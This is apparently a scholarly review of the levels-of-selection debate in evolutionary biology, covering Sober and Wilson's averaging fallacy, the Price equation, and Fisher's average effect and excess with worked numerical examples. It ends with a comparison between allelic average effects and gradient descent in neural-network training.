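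Natural selection does not strictly need replicators. Lewontin's 1970 conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. If plants 20 cm taller than average have offspring 10 cm taller than average, and tall plants leave more offspring, height can increase whatever mechanism connects parents and offspring. That connection can be indirect, as in birdsong. A young bird hears a song, stores it as some change in its brain and later sings it to other birds, so the song alternates between sound and brain structure. Godfrey-Smith still counts such songs as good candidates for replicators, but he thinks more complicated cases of cultural transmission may have no identifiable replicator.

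Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, in *Selection without replicators*, later argued that selection began among the molecules from which genes evolved, before there were any replicators. If they are right, evolution produced selection among replicators. The importance of genes would then be a fact about how life has developed on Earth, whereas Dawkins and Hull had tended to suggest that it was part of what "natural selection" means.

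Godfrey-Smith concludes that Hull's distinction was useful even though it didn't settle the dispute about averages. The S allele is a replicator whether or not its average fitness is a cause.

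## Sober and Wilson's averaging fallacy (1994 to 2011)

Sober and Lewontin objected that averaging an allele's fitness over organisms hides what happens to the organisms. In the 1990s Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that averaging an organism's fitness over groups likewise hides what happens to the groups. They used the term "averaging fallacy" for concluding from such an average that selection acts only at the lower level.

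Sober and Wilson wanted to revive group selection, which most biologists had rejected in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* (1994), they blamed that rejection on a misplaced emphasis on genes as replicators. They thought the real question was whether groups can be vehicles of selection, as organisms are. In a later essay for ProSocial World, Wilson used the term "naïve gene selectionism" for the belief that selection on genes is an argument against group selection.

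Wilson also rejects Williams's argument that only genes last long enough to be units of selection, and credits Sober's 1984 book with the answer. If a breeder lets only the longest-winged fruit flies reproduce, and wing length is heritable, wings get longer over the generations. The distribution of wing lengths persists and shifts, even though no fly's combination of genes ever recurs.

### Altruists in two groups

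Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an animal's own fitness and raises that of others. Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998) uses an example to explain how such behaviour can spread. There are two groups of 100 animals, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. Without any altruism, every animal would have 10 offspring. Each altruist has one fewer, and its help gives the other 99 members of its group a total of five more offspring. Offspring behave as their parents did.

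An altruist in the first group gets help from 19 others, so it has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 offspring, or about 9.96. A non-altruist there gets help from all 20 altruists and pays no cost, so it has 10 + 5 × 20/99, or about 11.01. The same calculation for the second group gives:

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
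| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups and become a smaller share of each. Yet they become more common in the population as a whole, because the group with more altruists has more offspring and most of the altruists live in it.

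This can't go on indefinitely if the groups stay apart. The overall share of altruists would rise for a while as the second group outgrew the first, but altruists would keep losing ground inside both groups and would eventually disappear. In the model, as *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys 2003) describes it, the population therefore re-forms into new groups in every cycle, and altruists can survive only if the new groups differ enough in their share of altruists. Random grouping would not produce large enough differences, because altruists and non-altruists could then expect equally helpful companions, and an altruist would have, on average, exactly one offspring fewer than a non-altruist.

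### A reversal known from statistics

Sober and Wilson explained the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. They illustrated this with the University of California, which people suspected in the 1970s of discriminating against women applicants. In *Review of Unto Others*, Blackmore found the example helpful.

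*A Crash Course in Multilevel Selection* (Junk, 2012) quotes a simplified version from the book. In it, 100 men and 100 women apply to two departments, which accept 57 of the men and 33 of the women. Neither department discriminates. One has 90 female and 10 male applicants and accepts 30% of each group. The other has 10 female and 90 male applicants and accepts 60% of each group. Women do worse overall because most of them applied to the department with the lower acceptance rate.

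The altruists are in the opposite position, since most of them are in the group where everyone does well. Their case is also more extreme, because they do worse within each group and still do better overall, whereas the two departments treat men and women alike.

Gildenhuys denies that the model is an example of Simpson's paradox. The label fits the single generation in the table, where the difference between altruists and others changes sign when the groups are combined, though it may not fit the model over many cycles. His more serious objection is to treating selection as something that operates on groups.

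### Where the inference goes wrong

Altruists have 12.38 offspring on average and non-altruists 11.62, and from these two averages alone one can correctly calculate that altruists will make up 51.6% of the offspring. The fallacy is to conclude that, because altruists were fitter on average, altruism spread by individual selection and group selection played no part.

To see why this doesn't follow, compare a trait that has nothing to do with groups. Suppose that animals with thick coats have 12.38 offspring wherever they live and animals with thin coats have 11.62. Now let both populations consist either of uneven groups, as before, or of two groups in which exactly half the animals have the trait:

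| | Altruism | Thick coat |
|---|---|---|
| Average offspring with the trait, uneven groups | 12.38 | 12.38 |
| Average offspring without it, uneven groups | 11.62 | 11.62 |
| Share with the trait in the next generation, uneven groups | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Share with the trait in the next generation, even groups | 47.8% | 51.6% |

When the groups are uneven, thick coats and altruism have the same averages and spread equally fast. If the groups are made alike, thick coats spread just as fast, but altruism declines. Altruism therefore spread partly because the groups differed, and the averages for the uneven groups can't show this.

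If averaging an allele's fitness over groups showed that there was no group selection, averaging it over organisms would equally show that there was no selection of organisms. A strict genic selectionist might accept that conclusion. But many opponents of group selection believed in individual selection, so they would need some reason other than the averages to treat groups and organisms differently.

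### Splitting the change between levels

If the average combines what happens within groups with what happens between them, a better calculation might keep the two apart. The usual tool is the Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price. When offspring take after their parents exactly and the groups start out equal in size, it says that

change in frequency × mean fitness = between-group part + within-group part.

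The between-group part measures the extent to which groups with more altruists have more offspring per member. The first group is 0.3 below the average frequency of altruists and 1.2 below the average of 12 offspring, and the second is equally far above both. The product of these differences is 0.36 for each group, so the between-group part, which is their average, is also 0.36. The within-group part is the average of p(1 − p) times the altruists' mean number of offspring minus the non-altruists', where p is a group's share of altruists. This is 0.16 × (−1.05), or −0.168, in both groups. Dividing both parts by the average of 12 offspring gives a gain of 3.0 percentage points from differences between groups and a loss of 1.4 from differences within them, which together account for the rise of 1.6 points.

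The equation's two parts do not always measure the strengths of group selection and individual selection. In the deer example from the discussion of Wimsatt, each deer's survival depended only on its own speed. Yet if the two herds are the same size, the share of fast deer rises from 50% to 60%, and the equation attributes 3.6 of those ten percentage points to differences between herds. So a calculation that separates the levels can mislead about causes too.

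The philosopher Samir Okasha compared methods of this kind in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). According to Kaplan's review of the same title, Okasha called results like the one for the deer "cross-level by-products", because selection at one level makes it look as if there is selection at another. Contextual analysis, the regression method that Heisler and Damuth introduced, gives the right result for the deer, but Okasha showed that it fails in other cases, such as meiotic drive.

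In this example, each mouse is a group of two alleles, and all mice leave equally many young. In a male with one t allele, t again leaves 1.8 copies and the normal allele 0.2, while in a mouse with two identical alleles each leaves one. The regression fits these numbers exactly. It adds 1.6 copies if an allele is t and subtracts 1.6 times the share of t in the mouse carrying it. Taken literally, the subtracted term means that selection works against mice with more t, even though all mice leave equally many young.

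Okasha concluded that no general formula can divide evolutionary change among its causes in cases like these, and that the right division depends on the biology. Kaplan agrees and wishes the book had more of that biology, such as how to estimate the key quantities in wild populations. The averaging fallacy is thus one instance of a wider problem, since we still have to find out what the groups do after replacing one average with two terms.

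### Heterozygote superiority reconsidered

In 1982 Sober used heterozygote superiority as his main example of a gene-level model that predicts correctly but leaves out the cause. He later classified the case differently. In *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem*, Sober and Wilson (1994) count both disputed models, one with genotype fitnesses and one with averaged allelic fitnesses, as models of individual selection.

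This fits their treatment of groups. Neither allele in an AS child does better than the other, so all the fitness differences are between bodies, whichever model a biologist uses.

Asking whether the differences lie within organisms or between them gives different answers from the same-direction test:

| Case | Same-direction test | Where the fitness differences are |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle-cell allele | No selection for or against S | Between organisms, so individual selection |
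| Pesticide resistance that helps every carrier | Genic selection | Between organisms, so individual selection |
| Meiotic drive in equally successful males | Genic selection | Within organisms, so genic selection |

The newer question is the better one to ask about levels of selection. A single SS birth could change the result of the same-direction test, but it can't change the answer to this question. The answer also doesn't depend on whether an allele helps all its carriers or only most of them.

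The change leaves part of the 1982 argument intact. It is still a mistake to infer from an allele's average fitness that selection is genic, and the population in which both homozygotes die still shows that allele frequencies can stay constant under heavy selection. But if the averaged model represents individual selection, the error lies in the interpretation someone adds to it, and the model itself is not a rival account with the wrong cause. The reversal in the effect of S, on which the 1982 argument mainly relied, is no longer evidence about the level of selection.

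Okasha (2006) went further and denied that heterozygote superiority is a clear case of a missing cause. The two groups of altruists are a clearer case, because the average there combines selection within groups, which works against altruists, with selection between groups, which favours them. Someone who sees only the average misses a whole process. The average for S combines the fates of AS and SS children, but the only process involved is selection between children. The average leaves out detail about that process, and a gene-level description that sorts alleles by partner, as Sterelny and Kitcher's does, can restore that detail.

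### Whether both descriptions are correct

The same remedy works for describing altruism without group selection. In the two-group example, 67.7% of an average altruist's companions are altruists, compared with 32.3% of an average non-altruist's. An altruist therefore has 9 + 5 × 0.677 offspring on average and a non-altruist 10 + 5 × 0.323, which again gives 12.38 and 11.62. This calculation assigns no fitness to groups and treats them as part of each individual's surroundings. Altruists do better on average because they live among more altruists.

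Several critics have defended descriptions of this kind. Gildenhuys's interpretation of the model requires neither a force of group selection nor a value for group fitness. Sterelny, who had already argued that one can treat an allele's partner as part of its environment, took a pluralist view of groups in *Return of the Group*. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations, which translate between the two kinds of description, support the view that both are correct. Daniel Dennett learned a good deal from *Unto Others*, but complained in *Altruists, Chumps, and Inconstant Pluralists* that some of its efforts to clarify the issues "muddy the waters".

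Many biologists now take a similar view of kin selection, Hamilton's explanation of altruism by the genes that relatives share. Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) quotes a 2014 article by Jonathan Birch and Okasha, which reports that most researchers on social evolution appear to regard kin selection and multilevel selection as equivalent, because either method correctly calculates the change in gene frequencies. In the example, an altruist's companions are more likely to be altruists by about 0.354, and altruism spreads if the benefit of 5 multiplied by 0.354 exceeds the cost of 1. Hamilton's rule has the same form, with relatedness in place of 0.354.

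Sober and Wilson accepted part of this. In 2002 they distinguished two kinds of pluralism. The first is the view that biologists can represent a single process in several equally good ways, so choosing between equivalent models is a matter of convention. The second is the factual claim that different kinds of selection occur in nature, in various combinations. Sober and Wilson objected to conventionalists who extend the first kind to levels of selection and say that no fact determines whether selection acted on groups or only on individuals.

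In a 2011 comment on Okasha's book, Sober replied that conventionalists ignore what realists mean by selection at a level. For realists, group selection means that groups differ in fitness because of their traits, and individual selection means that individuals in the same group do. Both occur in the two-group example. The second group outproduced the first because it had more altruists, and that remains true if one calculates each animal's fitness from its companions. Calculating the figures of 67.7% and 32.3% requires knowing how the groups were made up.

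This seems right as an answer to anyone who argues that there is no fact of the matter because the calculations are equivalent, but it doesn't settle what "group selection" should mean. Kaplan reports that Okasha distinguishes two ways of measuring a group's success, by the average fitness of its members or by the number of new groups it founds. Sober and Wilson's groups qualify only by the first measure, whereas Gould's species of cat qualified by the second. Someone could accept every fact about the altruists and still prefer to reserve the term for groups that reproduce as groups.

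There is a good reason, though, not to define individual selection by average fitness. Williams said in 1966 that he would spend four chapters defending the thesis that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist." He meant this as a claim about nature that evidence could disprove. But if every trait that spreads because its bearers are fitter on average counts as a product of individual selection, no evidence could count against his thesis.

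## Whether an average effect can be a cause (Fisher, and the debate since 2013)

The critics of genic selection, from Wimsatt to Sober and Wilson, distrusted averages taken over different circumstances, but medical researchers rely on them. If a trial shows that a drug saves lives on average, they conclude that it saves lives, even though it helps some patients more than others and may harm a few. R. A. Fisher, whom Mayr blamed for beanbag genetics, did much to establish this kind of reasoning by insisting that experimenters assign treatments at random. He also defined two averages for genes, only one of which resembles the result of a trial.

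### Comparing carriers and swapping alleles

Fisher's average excess compares the carriers of two alleles as they occur in the population. For plant height, it is the average height of the plants that carry A, counting each plant once per copy of A, minus the same average for a. When the trait is fitness, the average excess is w_A − w_a, the difference in allelic fitness that determines whether A spreads.

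Fisher's average effect is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the trait from the number of A alleles an individual carries (0, 1 or 2). He also described it as the change in the trait that would result if an experimenter turned some copies of one allele into the other.

Suppose that each copy of A adds 5 cm, so that aa, Aa and AA plants are 50, 55 and 60 cm tall, and that each allele has a frequency of 50%. The inbreeding coefficient F measures how much more often than chance a plant inherits two copies of the same allele. F is 0 under random mating and 1 when every plant is a homozygote.

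| | F = 0 | F = 1/2 | F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AA, Aa, aa | 25%, 50%, 25% | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Mean height for copies of A | 57.5 cm | 58.75 cm | 60 cm |
| Mean height for copies of a | 52.5 cm | 51.25 cm | 50 cm |
| Average excess | 5 cm | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
| Average effect | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

The average effect stays at 5 cm because a copy of A adds 5 cm whatever allele it is paired with. The average excess doubles because an A in an inbred population is usually paired with another A, so the comparison includes the partner's 5 cm too. Comparing people who take vitamins with people who don't has the same problem if the vitamin takers also exercise more.

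Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, gives the general rule that the average excess equals the average effect multiplied by 1 + F. The two are equal under random mating, which most examples in the dispute assume. If the alleles interact, inbreeding also changes the average effect. When the sickle-cell allele S has a frequency of 1/9, both are zero for fitness under random mating. In the earlier example where relatives often had children together and 20% of S copies had an S partner, the average excess is −0.070 and the average effect is −0.064.

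### When the slope matches the experiment

Falconer also found that if an experimenter turns randomly chosen copies of a into A, the mean change usually differs from the slope of the line, unless mating is random or the alleles don't interact. This surprised him, since Fisher seemed to have built the concept on such swaps.

In *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, Lee and Chow (2013) argue that Fisher had a more careful experiment in mind. In their example, a population has 40 aa, 40 Aa and 20 AA organisms. Turning an aa into an Aa raises the trait by 3 units, but turning an Aa into an AA lowers it by 2. Two-thirds of the a alleles are in aa organisms and a third are in Aa organisms, so replacing randomly chosen a alleles with A would raise the trait by 4/3 of a unit on average, while the regression slope is only 6/7.

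Random swaps also disturb the way alleles pair up, which Fisher wanted to hold constant. Lee and Chow measure this pairing by squaring half the heterozygotes' share and dividing by the product of the homozygotes' shares. The ratio is 1 under random mating and 1/2 in their population. Keeping it at 1/2 requires four swaps of the first kind for every three of the second. Each swap of the first kind adds 3 units to the total and each of the second subtracts 2, so seven swaps add 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6 units. The average of 6/7 per swap matches the slope, although no single swap changes the total by that amount.

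This agreement holds only if genotypes and environments are independent. Lee and Chow use geneticists' standard joke about a "chopstick gene" to show how it can fail. A study that mixed Europeans and East Asians would find many alleles associated with skill at using chopsticks, because the two groups differ in both allele frequencies and eating habits. Such an allele would have a positive regression slope, but giving it to someone would not improve their skill.

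Selection can create the same problem. Lee and Chow simulated 20,000 organisms whose genotypes gave them survival chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then randomly raised or lowered each organism's chance by 0.3 to represent its environment. Replacing one allele always changed the chance by 0.10. The slope was also 0.10 among newly fertilised eggs, but only 0.06 among the survivors, because an organism with a poor genotype was unlikely to survive without a good environment. On these figures, about 88% of the survivors with the worst genotype would have had the good environment, compared with 75% of those with the best. Selection therefore makes genotype and environment depend on each other even when they start out independent, which is why Lee and Chow prefer to define the average effect by the experiment.

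Nobody can perform that experiment on people, but inheritance comes close to it. A parent with two different alleles passes one of them on at random, much as a trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* defines the causal effect of a transmitted allele as the average difference between a child's trait with it and without it. An association between transmission and a trait can still come from a neighbouring gene on the same chromosome, but not from a cultural difference between populations, such as the use of chopsticks.

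### What a drug trial can show

The comparison with medicine casts doubt on Sober and Lewontin's requirement that a cause work in the same direction in everyone. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in patients of one type and lowers it by 10 points in patients of another. In a hospital where 70% of patients are of the first type, the average effect is a gain of 11 points. Giving everyone the drug would produce 11 more recoveries per hundred patients, although it would harm the 30 patients of the second type. A doctor should want to know which patients those are, but it would be strange to deny that the drug caused the extra recoveries.

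By the same reasoning, an allele's average effect on survival can be causal even if the allele harms some of its carriers. In the worked example, when S has a frequency of 1%, replacing a randomly chosen A with S raises the expected survival of the child who has it by about 0.09. Although this figure is an average, the claim is still about what would happen to children if an allele were replaced, so it isn't just bookkeeping.

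An average effect can also be zero when the individual effects are not. If only a third of the patients were of the first type, the drug's gains and losses would cancel, and a trial would find no average effect even though the drug helped some patients and harmed others. Likewise, replacing an A with S at the equilibrium raises survival by 0.1 in eight cases out of nine and lowers it by 0.8 in the ninth, so the average is zero although the allele affects every child's chance of survival. A nonzero average effect is therefore good evidence that an allele makes a difference, provided the comparison is fair, but an average of zero is not evidence that it makes none. The effects cancel in the same way in Sober and Lewontin's population, where both homozygotes die, so the genic selectionist has to report the effect separately for each partner allele.

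An average effect also describes a small change to the population. Lee and Chow point out that it depends on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that treating one individual doesn't alter the effect on others. Vaccine trials can violate this assumption, because vaccinating some people protects their neighbours. In Fisher's own example, cows receive alleles for more milk, and their daughters grow up better fed and give still more milk. He excluded that further gain from the average effect.

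The average effect of replacing A with S predicts only what small changes in frequency would do. When S is at 1%, a few replacements would improve survival, but replacing every A would leave a population of SS children and reduce mean fitness from 0.90 to 0.2. This limit doesn't make the average effect less causal. An antibiotic trial in a hundred patients measures a causal effect too, even though we can't use it to predict what would happen if a whole country took the drug.

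The comparison also doesn't decide which level selection acts on, since Mayr or Gould could accept that alleles cause differences in survival. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* considers using Fisher's argument to give that rule a causal meaning too, so the argument isn't limited to effects within one body.

### Causes and the Price equation

An average effect has a causal meaning because someone has specified an experiment. The parts of a general formula for evolutionary change need some comparable assumption. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, make this case about the Price equation, which the discussion of altruism used to separate changes within and between groups. In its simplest form,

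change in frequency = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(wδ)/w̄.

Here z is an allele's share of an organism's genotype at the locus (0, 1/2 or 1), w is the number of successful eggs or sperm the organism produces, and δ is the allele's share among those eggs or sperm minus z. The first term is the covariance of relative fitness and z, which measures how much they vary together. The second is the average of wδ, divided by mean fitness. Biologists often call the first term natural selection and the second transmission bias, which includes meiotic drive and mutation.

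Okasha and Otsuka object that fitness and z may vary together because something else affects both, as in the chopstick example. Their second, less familiar objection is that two causes needn't make separate contributions that add up to the total. This objection applies even if one calls every such association selection.

A made-up population of mice shows how this happens. Half the mice have no t allele. The other half have one, and pass it to 90% of their successful eggs or sperm, but produce only half as many of them. The frequency of t rises from 25% to 30%. Removing each cause in turn gives:

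| | Change in the frequency of t |
|---|---|
| Both causes present | +5.0 points |
| Equal transmission of both alleles | −8.3 points |
| Equal fitness for all mice | +20.0 points |

Meiotic drive therefore made a difference of +13.3 points, and the fitness differences made one of −15. Those add up to −1.7, but the total change was +5. The drive has less effect when the mice that have it produce fewer young, so each cause's contribution depends on the other. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the terms of the equation have a causal meaning only with added assumptions about what influences what. Even calculating the row with equal fitness requires assuming that changing a mouse's fitness would leave its alleles and their transmission as they were.

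In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (2026) rejects their method of removing causes and thinks partial derivatives give a better causal account. A partial derivative is the rate at which the result changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Using partial derivatives would avoid asking what happens when selection disappears altogether, but it still requires a reason to believe that one quantity could change without the others.

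In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the biologist Frank (2026) agrees that splitting a change into parts is only algebra until someone chooses what to hold constant. Fisher chose to hold the average effects constant and let the allele frequencies change. In the earlier example with S at 30%, his theorem gives a rise of 0.0138 in mean fitness, but the actual rise was 0.0123. Fisher's method attributes the 0.0015 shortfall to a changed "environment", which includes the alleles' partners. Here, the environment changed because selection itself made S rarer.

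Frank doesn't expect people who find this way of isolating selection useful to agree with those who find it deeply misleading. He thinks causal interpretation nearly always has a subjective element. The choice of question does have one, since someone who wants to know how mean fitness evolves needs the whole 0.0123. But once the question is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, whether replacing a few A alleles with S would save lives is a fact about the population.

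### Queller and the Gouldian knot

The biologist David Queller (2020) used this kind of causal reasoning to defend the gene's-eye view in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords*. The title alludes to the Gordian knot, which Alexander the Great is supposed to have cut with his sword. The "Gouldian knot" is the tangle of interactions that Gould thought made single genes unsuitable as causes, and the "Fisherian swords" are three ideas Queller finds in Fisher's work for cutting it.

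One is the average excess. Calculating the change in one generation requires only a difference in average fitness, but Queller concedes that the average excess isn't causal. He takes the other two more seriously. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of evolution due to selection, so it excludes mutation and changes in the environment, among other things. It also covers only effects that pass to the next generation, which leaves out much of what affects an organism's survival.

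Queller argues that a cause of selection has to affect both fitness and inheritance. Changing an allele in a parent alters both the parent's chance of reproducing and what its offspring inherit, whereas changing the parent's body alters only its chance of reproducing. If a gardener stakes up a drooping plant, the plant may leave more seeds, but its seedlings will still droop. Queller concludes that genes are the root cause of selection.

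This is a good reason to include genes in any explanation of lasting change. But it builds inheritance into the meaning of selection, and Mayr asked about who lives and dies in a single generation. Brandon's side could reply that the gardener's stake did change which plants succeeded.

In the rest of the paper, Queller asks which other genes we need to know about to explain an allele's success. Queller writes the fitness of a copy of allele A as the sum of three contributions: one from A itself, one from an allele B elsewhere, and one that occurs only when A and B are together. B then matters to the competition between A and its rival a in just two ways. It is a co-replicator if it occurs more often or less often with A than with a, and a co-interactor if it changes the effect of A.

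Suppose that survival is 40% with neither allele, A alone adds 10 points, B alone adds 20, and having both takes away 30 points from the sum:

| | With B | Without B | Share of copies with B | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| a | 60% | 40% | 40% | 48% |

A is four points behind a. Queller's method gets this difference by adding 10 points for A's own effect and 4 for A being found with B more often (20 points × 0.2), then subtracting 18 for the interaction between A and B (30 points × 0.6). If B were equally common among carriers of A and of a, and didn't change A's effect, it would contribute nothing to the difference, however many lives it saved.

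Many of the connections in Gould's knot are therefore irrelevant to any one allele. Genes that don't vary in the population are also irrelevant, even if the organism would die without them. Queller then considered indirect connections through other genes. If B merely occurs together with a third allele, C, that adds nothing to the explanation of A. C matters indirectly mainly when A occurs together with B and B interacts with C. These indirect connections therefore don't normally extend through the whole genome.

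Queller thinks this removes the bookkeeping objection. He adds that the critics' preferred models have the same weakness, since genotype fitnesses are averages too. Both replies are sound. But the first, like Sterelny and Kitcher's reply, gives up Williams's idea that each allele has one mean effect. Queller says that a single-gene account is a good causal account only where gene effects are additive and genes aren't correlated.

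Queller's method also identifies which genes matter, but it doesn't show that they are few. The explanation is manageable if an allele has two co-interactors, but with two hundred, Gould's complaint applies again in practice. The number would have to be measured, because Queller's argument relies on the structure of the equations.

Queller is less convincing about Sober and Lewontin's population in which all homozygotes die. He says they unfairly compared a genotype model that included the reshuffling of alleles between generations with a gene-level model that left it out. But their main objection was about the deaths, which happen before any reshuffling. Queller's interaction term answers that objection better, because it shows that each allele helps when paired with the other allele and harms when paired with a copy of itself.

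### Carrying an average to another population

The drug that gained 11 points in one hospital would lose a point in another where only 30% of patients were of the type it helps. S behaves in the same way. In Hedrick's figures for Kenya, one S allele helps people who have at most one copy of the α-globin deletion but harms people who have two. If S is rare and the two loci combine at random, its average effect depends on how common the deletion is:

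| Frequency of the α-globin deletion | Average effect of S on fitness |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.40 |
| 50% | +0.19 |
| 90% | −0.08 |

Each of these could be a correct causal average for its own population. If we used the first average to predict S's effect in the third population, we would get even the direction wrong.

Geneticists can't avoid the difficulty by measuring an allele's effect on every genetic background. *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* counts roughly 10 million places in the human genome where a single DNA letter varies and both versions are reasonably common. With three possible genotypes at each place, there are three to the power of ten million possible combinations, so almost none of them have ever existed. Researchers can estimate average effects, but they need evidence to determine how well those averages transfer.

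In people with recent ancestors from different continents, one stretch of a chromosome may come from an African ancestor and the next from a European one, so researchers can compare an allele's effect on stretches of each kind. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* cites recent findings that average effects are "highly similar" whichever ancestry the stretch has. That counts against the idea that most alleles resemble S, whose effect changes greatly from one background to another.

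Many polygenic scores, which add up the associations of thousands of DNA variants to predict a trait, perform poorly in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original study. This can happen even when the causal alleles have the same effects in both groups, because many of the variants only lie near the alleles that affect the trait. Suppose a causal allele adds 1 cm to height in every population, and a nearby marker has no effect on height. In one population, the causal allele accompanies 90% of the copies of the marker and 10% of the copies of the marker's alternative, so the marker appears to add 0.8 cm. In another population, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the marker appears to add only 0.1 cm.

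A failure to transfer therefore doesn't by itself show that an allele's effect depends on context, and a successful transfer doesn't show that the effect is the same in everyone. The research on ancestry distinguishes an allele's effect in one individual from its average effect in a group. Two groups can have the same average if each contains a similar mixture of people whom the allele helps and people whom it harms.

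## Parameter gradients compared with allelic average effects (2008 to the present)

Fisher's average effect credits an allele with the difference it makes when it replaces another. Training a neural network also divides up credit. A network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. These rates make up the gradient. The method then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

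Several biologists and computer scientists have compared this process with natural selection. They weren't trying to settle the bookkeeping dispute, so applying their mathematics to it goes beyond their own work.

### Averaging over examples

The loss is normally an average over many examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. Suppose a model has a single parameter, t. The loss is (t − 1)²/2 on half the examples, called "plus" examples, and (t + 1)²/2 on the other half, called "minus" examples. It is lowest at t = 1 for plus examples and at t = −1 for minus examples. The gradients are t − 1 and t + 1, which average to t.

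| | Gradient on plus examples | Gradient on minus examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| A parameter that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When t is 0, raising it slightly would help on half the examples and do equal harm on the other half. The average gradient is zero, as it would be for a parameter the model never used, so gradient descent changes neither. Similarly, at a frequency of 1/9, the sickle-cell allele has no average effect on survival but affects the survival of every child who has it. As with Sober and Lewontin's populations, one can tell t from an unused parameter by disturbing them. If someone sets both to 0.5, training moves t back towards 0, while the unused parameter keeps its new value.

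The average also depends on the mix of examples. At t = 0, the gradient is −0.4 if 70% are plus examples, so t rises, and +0.4 if only 30% are, so t falls. Mayr's point about alleles also applies to t, because the direction of t's effect on the loss depends on the data.

The gradient of zero is still correct, because a very small change in t would leave the average loss almost unchanged. It is also easier to interpret causally than most figures in genetics. A programmer can change one parameter, keep everything else the same and calculate the loss again, so there is no equivalent of the chopstick gene.

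This kind of cancellation occurs in real language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and treated each token as an example. They measured cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the total by the sum of the separate absolute values, then subtracting the result from one. For the gradients in the table, this gives 1 when t is 0 and 0.5 when t is 0.5.

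They found that the loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly more slowly. Around that time, improvements on some tokens increasingly came with setbacks on others. Cancellation between the changes in loss on different tokens rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of those changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5. The overall improvement is the average size multiplied by one minus the cancellation, so it fell from 0.375 to 0.025. Greater cancellation reduced it by a factor of 10, and the smaller changes by a factor of only 1.5. Larger models generally slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards.

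The tenfold figure comes from an identity, so it shows where the slowdown occurs but not why. Mircea and colleagues needed a separate argument that opposing gradients were responsible. They showed that when training steps are small, the change in loss on each token depends on how its gradient aligns with the step, and that gradient opposition contributed most to the cancellation. They estimated this opposition with a method that takes less compute than calculating every token's gradient.

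### One setting of the other parameters

Training examples correspond roughly to the environments in which an allele's carriers live. The other parameters correspond to the other genes, but gradient descent does not average over them as population genetics does. An allele's average fitness is taken over all the genetic backgrounds in a population. Ordinary gradient descent has only one network, and it computes each parameter's gradient with the others at their current values.

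Suppose a model multiplies two parameters, a and b, and should produce 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The gradient for a is b(ab − 1), which is −b when a is 0. If b is 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 and training raises a. If b is −0.5, the gradient is +0.5 and training lowers a. The effect of a depends on b as strongly as the effect of the sickle-cell allele depends on the allele it is paired with. But the network has only one value of b at a time, so gradient descent never averages −0.5 with +0.5, and Sober and Lewontin's complaint that an average hides opposite effects in different genetic backgrounds doesn't apply.

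Training with small steps leads to two positive numbers in one case and two negative numbers in the other, and each pair multiplies to 1. Dawkins's coach likewise ended up with a crew of all English speakers or all German speakers, but the coach had crews of both kinds to compare along the way.

In his 2026 paper, Frank argues that natural selection and backpropagation, the usual algorithm for calculating gradients, both assign credit by the chain rule. This rule of calculus gives the effect of a change in one part on the final result. In the example, the output changes b times as fast as a, and the loss changes ab − 1 times as fast as the output. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient, b(ab − 1). The same rule applies in a large network, where the chain has many more links.

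Frank notes that interactions interfere with this division of credit in both evolution and machine learning, though he thinks it usually works well enough. Training changes all the parameters together, although each one's gradient assumes that the others stay fixed. Starting with a and b both at 0.1, one can compare a large step with a small one:

| | Both move to 0.595 | Both move to 0.1495 |
|---|---|---|
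| Fall in loss from changing a alone | 0.048 | 0.0049 |
| Fall in loss from changing b alone | 0.048 | 0.0049 |
| Sum of the separate falls | 0.096 | 0.0098 |
| Actual fall in loss | 0.281 | 0.0122 |

With the large step, most of the improvement comes from changing a and b together, and neither parameter's separate effect includes that part. With the small step, the separate effects account for about four-fifths of the improvement. Training in small steps keeps the error from omitting the joint effect small, and the gradient is recalculated at each step, much as geneticists recalculate allelic fitnesses every generation.

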